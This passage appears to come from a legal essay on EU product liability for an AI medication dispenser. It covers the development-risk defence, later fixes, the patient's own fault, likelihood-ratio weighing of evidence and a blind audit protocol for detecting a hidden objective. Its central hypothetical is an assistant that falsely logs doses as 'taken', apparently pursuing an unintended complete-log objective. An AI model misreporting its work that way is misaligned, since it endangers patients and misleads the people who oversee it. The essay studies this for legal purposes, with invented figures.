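Article 18 allows Member States to make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. Member States can keep existing rules of this kind if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New rules must be proportionate, justified by the public interest and limited to specific categories of products.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports the plans of Finland, Germany and Hungary, and Bandon-Tourret and Clarac describe the French rule.

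| Country | Where it excludes or limits the defence |
|---|---|
| Finland | All products |
| France | Products derived from the human body |
| Germany | Genetically modified products; a separate law without this defence covers licensed medicines |
| Hungary | Medicines used as instructed |

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Régime de responsabilité du producteur en cas de dommage* (2023) explains the French rule, which the court upheld in March 2023. Under the 1985 directive, Luxembourg also excluded the defence for all products, and Spain excluded it for medicines and food.

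Only a general exclusion of the knowledge defence clearly helps the patient, because a device that dispenses medicine is not itself a medicine. With the same evidence, she could defeat that defence automatically in Finland but would have to argue against it in Germany.

### What a later fix proves

Three weeks after the seizure, the manufacturer retrains the model and sends out an update. Under Article 7(3) and recital 35, the update cannot be the sole reason for finding the old version defective, but a judge may consider it together with other evidence. American federal courts are stricter. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a later safety measure to prove a defect, though she can use it for some other purposes.

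The patient gains most from knowing exactly what the manufacturer changed. If it changed only the scoring rule, and false entries fell from 80 in 100 runs to 2, that is good evidence that the old rule helped cause them. If it also replaced the sensor software, the expert has to test each change separately. If the new sensor software alone produces the improvement, that supports the manufacturer's account.

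An update that leaves the rate at 80 does not show that the old version was free of the fault either, since the company may have tried to correct it and failed.

A fix can also weaken the knowledge defence. If an engineer found the fault in one afternoon with a method available before launch, the company will struggle to prove that nobody could have found it earlier. But if she needed a technique published the week before, the fix is consistent with the defence. Internal messages about how the fault was found may therefore matter more than the fix itself.

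### The patient's own fault

Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom she is responsible, contributed to the damage. A visiting neighbour who closed the drawer would normally be a third party, whose conduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

The company will say that the patient should have taken her tablet. Forgetting it is weak evidence of fault, because people buy the assistant to keep them from forgetting. Her claim is weaker if she deliberately covered the sensor or lied to the assistant to stop the reminders. If the damage comes to €60,000 and the judge attributes a quarter of it to her conduct, she receives €45,000.

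Failing to install an update can also count as fault, but Recital 55 gives this example only for an update that would have prevented or lessened the damage. Proving that the claimant ignored a notification is therefore not enough. If the expert installs the missing update and the assistant still makes 78 false entries in 100 runs, the claimant's failure to install it made almost no difference. A judge should also consider whether the notification mentioned safety or promised only "a smoother experience".

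The company could also argue that she would have ignored a second reminder. If that is true, the missing reminder did not cause the seizure, and she recovers nothing for the seizure. The drawer readings may settle this, but the dose log cannot, because its entries are in dispute. If she left the tablet in the drawer after the first reminder on 20 earlier evenings and removed it after the second on 18 of them, a second reminder would probably have worked on the evening of her seizure too.

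## Weighing all the evidence in one case

At the end of the trial, the judge has test results, an interpretability finding, the manufacturer's answers and the ordinary facts of the evening, and has to work out what they prove together. A likelihood ratio can help. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it turns the odds before the evidence into the odds after it:

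odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The medication assistant can serve as an example, but all the numbers for it are invented, including the costs of testing it.

### From 20 to 60 per cent

Suppose that before the experts testify, the judge thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model pursues a complete log. The odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

The patient's expert then reports that, in the behavioural tests, the assistant makes false entries while the sensor is working, but far fewer when an honest entry would also close the evening's task. This pattern appears in 60 per cent of models that pursue a complete log and 15 per cent of those that do not. The ratio is 60/15, or 4, so the odds become 1 to 1 and the probability rises to 50 per cent.

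The expert also used an interpretability method, which gave a positive result for a complete-log objective in the patient's version. The method has a detection rate of 45 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent, so its likelihood ratio is 45/30, or 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 1, and the probability rises to 60 per cent.

If the probability that the model has the objective starts at 20 per cent, the behavioural tests raise it to 50 per cent. A lawyer might wrongly argue that it is 85 per cent, because only 15 per cent of models without the objective show the behavioural pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the share of models without the objective that show the pattern with the share of models showing the pattern that lack the objective.

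### An unknown false-alarm rate

The interpretability finding would be much stronger evidence if the method raised fewer false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, its ratio is 4.5 and the final probability is 82 per cent. At 45 per cent, the method reports the objective equally often in models with and without it, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50 per cent. If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the patient would establish the objective at a probability of 82 or 60 per cent, but not at exactly 50. If nobody has measured the false-alarm rate, the judge cannot know which of these probabilities is right.

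The main European guidance on such ratios is the 2015 *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*, from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI). Under this guideline, an expert who knows too little to assign a ratio cannot evaluate the finding. The patient's expert could still tell the court what the method reported, but not how strongly that result supports her claim.

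Results from a small study are very uncertain. If the method wrongly flags 2 of 20 models that don't have the objective, the measured false alarm rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 32 per cent. The final probability could then be from 59 to 97 per cent, even if the detection rate is exactly 45 per cent. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that experts should report how precise their ratios are, since any estimate from a sample is uncertain.

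The false-alarm rate also has to come from models that resemble the patient's version. Suppose the method raises false alarms in 10 per cent of all models without the objective, but in 45 per cent of those that show the same pattern of false entries for some other reason. The judge already knows that the patient's version shows this pattern, so the relevant rate is 45 per cent, and the finding adds nothing to the evidence that this version has the objective.

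### Evidence from the same transcripts

Multiplying two ratios can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a second expert reads the transcripts of the same test runs and concludes from the assistant's reasoning text that it pursues a complete log. By itself, this conclusion would also have a ratio of 4. Multiplying the two ratios gives 16, which would raise the probability from 20 to 80 per cent.

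But someone who has just read 80 false entries may conclude that the model has a complete-log objective whether or not it does. Suppose that, among models showing the behavioural pattern, readers report the objective in 90 per cent of those that have it and 75 per cent of those that do not. The second expert's finding then has a likelihood ratio of only 90/75, or 1.2. The two findings together have a ratio of 4.8, which gives a probability of 55 per cent instead of 80.

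In general, for a claim H and two findings A and B:

P(A and B | H) / P(A and B | not H) = [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A and H) / P(B | A and not H)]

The last part is the ratio for B once the judge knows A. It equals the ratio for B alone only in special cases, such as when A and B are independent both if H is true and if H is false.

The British murder trial of Sally Clark shows the harm this mistake can do. Her two baby sons had died in similar circumstances, in 1996 and 1998. The paediatrician Roy Meadow put the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, then squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. That calculation treats the deaths as independent, but genetic or environmental factors may make a second death in the same family more likely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later reversed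 the conviction.

The second expert could reduce the overlap by reading transcripts from new test runs. Some overlap would remain if the same thing could mislead both experts, such as a model's habit of writing about finishing the log.

### Objective and defect

The same evidence can make a defect almost certain while leaving the objective uncertain. We can divide the judge's initial 80 per cent for "no complete-log objective" equally between two possibilities. Either the assistant has another software fault that regularly causes false entries, or the software is sound and the sensor misread the drawer once, which the public would tolerate. The behavioural pattern appears in 28 per cent of assistants with another software fault and 2 per cent of those with sound software, an average of the 15 per cent used before. The interpretability method has a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent in both groups.

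| Stage (invented numbers) | Complete-log objective | Another software fault | No software fault | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experts testify | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| After the behavioural pattern | 50% | 47% | 3% | 97% |
| After the interpretability finding | 60% | 37% | 3% | 97% |

The behavioural tests almost settle whether the assistant is defective, because repeated false entries with a working sensor are hard to explain without a software fault. The interpretability finding only makes one kind of software fault more probable and the other less probable. If the court has to decide only whether there was a defect, it gains nothing by paying for that finding.

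Evidence that the model probably pursues the unintended objective also doesn't establish that a defect is probable. If a separate program blocks the false entries, even an 82 per cent chance that the model pursues that objective is little evidence of a defect.

### Whether courts should use numbers

Forensic laboratories in Europe already use likelihood ratios. ENFSI recommends them for all forensic disciplines, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that the institute has used them throughout its work since 2010. Several of the guideline's rules would suit a product liability case, although they do not bind the judge.

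Before examining anything, an expert should estimate how probable each possible result is under each side's account. If the examination is unlikely to distinguish the two accounts, the expert should tell whoever ordered it. This step would rule out a method that reports an unintended objective in 45 per cent of models whether or not they have one, before anyone had paid for the analysis.

The expert should also keep to the original question when the results are disappointing. ENFSI gives the example of a suspect accused of kicking in a double-glazed window. The examiner expects many fragments from both panes on the suspect's clothes but finds only two, both matching the same pane. Asking only whether those two fragments came from that pane would be misleading, because finding so few is evidence against the accusation. Likewise, an expert who finds no cause for the false entries should not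 switch to the easier, undisputed claim that the model tracks whether the log is complete.

In *A Primer for Legal Practitioners*, Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) explain that experts should give the probability of their findings under each account, never the probability that an account is true. The patient's expert could say that the test results are four times as probable if the model pursues a complete log, but not that there is a 50 per cent chance that it does. The judge still decides what the evidence as a whole proves.

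Numerical models of proof still have only minority support among legal scholars. The most serious objection is that the starting odds depend on how the judge divides up the possible explanations, even when the assistant is the same. A judge who gives equal chances to five explanations (a complete log, "taken" entries, the fewest steps, a mishandled signal and a bad sensor) starts each at 20 per cent. If the judge splits the bad sensor into a faulty switch and a loose cable, each explanation starts at 17 per cent. If the judge considers only "objective" and "no objective", each starts at 50 per cent.

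An experiment could provide better starting odds for an AI model, though no equivalent is possible for a defendant in a criminal trial. A laboratory could repeat the manufacturer's training 40 times with different random starting points and count how many of the resulting models acquire the unintended objective. If eight do, 20 per cent is a reasonable starting probability.

If no such experiment exists, the judge can try a range of starting points and see whether the outcome changes. The table shows the results of doing this for three false-alarm rates, with the same behavioural pattern and a detection rate of 45 per cent.

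| Starting probability (all numbers invented) | Result with 10% false alarms | Result with 30% false alarms | Result with 45% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 24% | 17% |
| 10% | 67% | 40% | 31% |
| 20% | 82% | 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 92% | 80% | 73% |

When the evidence is strong, the starting probability hardly matters. In *State v. Boyd*, a 1983 paternity case from Minnesota, an expert's figures implied that about 1 in 1,121 unrelated men would match the child genetically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that, with this evidence, any starting probability above about 0.8 per cent leads to a probability of paternity above 90 per cent. The patient's two findings have a joint ratio of only 6, which is "weak support" on the illustrative scale in the ENFSI guideline, but weak support can still decide a civil case if the judge was already nearly persuaded.

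Probabilities are also hard to reconcile with the way courts decide a claim one element at a time. A judge who is 70 per cent sure of the defect and 70 per cent sure of the causal link might accept both, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49 per cent. Philosophers have proposed several solutions, but each has its critics.

Experts disagree about what a likelihood ratio can be based on. ENFSI accepts an expert's documented experience when data are lacking, but *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects ratios based on personal probabilities. The stricter view is more convincing for AI objectives, because experts who work with commercial models get so little feedback on whether their judgments were right.

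The expert should therefore give a ratio only if someone has measured the rates behind it. The judge can use a table like the one above to check whether the conclusion depends on a guess. If the judge put the chance of an unintended objective at 60 per cent, that figure would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

### Three endings

If the manufacturer kept the right version, the patient may win on the model's behaviour alone, and the judgment does not have to mention what the model was pursuing. Her expert gets 80 false entries in 100 runs with a working sensor, and the judge finds that the public is entitled to expect better. A seizure is a typical result of missing a dose of epilepsy medicine, so the court presumes that the defect caused hers, and the manufacturer cannot disprove it. The court awards her €60,000.

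Suppose instead that the manufacturer kept the weights but lost the household memory. In the laboratory, the assistant makes no false entries when its memory is blank. Twelve other households have reported false entries, all after several months of use, so stored conversations may trigger the fault. The judge thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a complete-log objective, a 40 per cent chance of another software fault and a 35 per cent chance of a single sensor error. The first two would be defects, and their combined chance of 65 per cent would not normally convince a German judge. But nobody can recreate the lost conversations, so proof is excessively difficult, and the court presumes the defect under Article 10(4). The manufacturer cannot rebut the presumption by showing that the assistant was safe, because it has lost the same evidence.

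A patient with less evidence loses. She has one false log entry, no sensor readings and no surviving copy of the model version that made the entry. A second dispenser, running a later version, works correctly for a month. Her expert reports that the later version has an internal objective of keeping a complete log, but nobody has measured how often the expert's method gives false alarms. The judge puts the chance of a defect at 20 per cent, which he does not consider likely, and dismisses the claim. The model in her home may still have pursued a complete log every evening until an update replaced it.

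### A test that a court could order

If the objective does matter, for instance because the manufacturer argues that the laboratory results do not apply to the patient's evening, a court could order a blind test with these rules:

1. *Fix the version.* The manufacturer gives a neutral laboratory the weights, system prompt, household memory and sensor software. The laboratory records a digital fingerprint of each file.

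2. *State the hypotheses first.* Each side files its explanation and the results it predicts, and chooses half of the test evenings, in the spirit of the adversarial testing that Abebe and colleagues propose.

3. *Build comparison models.* The laboratory prepares the same kind of set as for measuring false alarms, 40 retrained copies, half of them with a complete-log objective. Some of the other half should make false entries for another reason, such as a habit of writing "taken" at nine o'clock. The laboratory should also plant the objective in more than one way. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that average audit success ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of training to 22.2 per cent for the hardest.

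4. *Hide the labels.* The laboratory places the patient's version among the copies and gives them all the same household memory. The analysts do not know which model is which.

5. *Use two independent teams.* Each files its answers before seeing the other's, and the laboratory calculates error rates for each team separately. The teams should use different tools if they can.

6. *Report every analysis.* This includes those that crashed or gave no answer. In the study of circuits in GPT-2 small, Mahale kept a dated list of departures from the plan, noting whether each decision came before or after the result it affected. Mahale also drafted two summaries in advance, one for each possible outcome.

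The Barry George case shows why the hypotheses must stay the same throughout an analysis. George was convicted of murdering Jill Dando, partly because of a particle of gunshot residue in his pocket. A forensic expert later estimated the chance of such evidence at 1 in 100 under each of two hypotheses, which gave a likelihood ratio of 1. George won an appeal in 2007. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the expert had switched between pairs of hypotheses, which made the ratio meaningless.

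### What the test would cost

The 40 copies would cost €20,000 at €500 each. Two teams working 30 days each at €1,200 a day would cost €72,000, and 20 days of the laboratory's time would cost €24,000. With €4,000 for computing, the total would be €120,000, twice what the patient is claiming.

The European Union's directive requires disclosure to be proportionate but sets no ceiling on the cost of expert evidence. If a judge allowed a quarter of a claim's value for this test, the claim would have to be worth at least €480,000. One claim for a catastrophic injury could reach that amount, as could eight patients' claims of €60,000 each. Even then, the test would waste money if the model's behaviour had already proved the defect and nothing else in the case depended on the objective.

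Cheaper versions answer narrower questions.

| Version | Invented cost | Share of a €60,000 claim | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert tests the patient's version | €6,000 | 10% | How often the assistant makes false entries with a working sensor |
| The expert also files predictions and tests the supplier's original model | €12,000 | 20% | Which explanation predicts best, and whether the seller's training created the fault |
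| One team examines ten retrained copies without labels | €26,000 | 43% | A rough idea of whether the method works |
| Full protocol | €120,000 | 200% | Whether two teams find the objective, with error rates for both |

For this patient, the €12,000 version of the test is probably the best choice. The test with ten copies is poor value because only five would lack the objective. Even if the team raised no false alarms on those five, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45 per cent. With a detection rate of 45 per cent, the team might then be as likely to report the objective when it is absent as when it is present, which would make the finding worthless.

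Courts could also share the expense. If a regulator or a group of insurers paid €200,000 for a library of comparison models and 50 courts each used it for one case, it would cost €4,000 per case. The AuditBench models are already public, but someone would have to add models without a planted behaviour. An expert would also need to test a few copies of the dispenser's own model, because error rates measured on the library might not apply to it.
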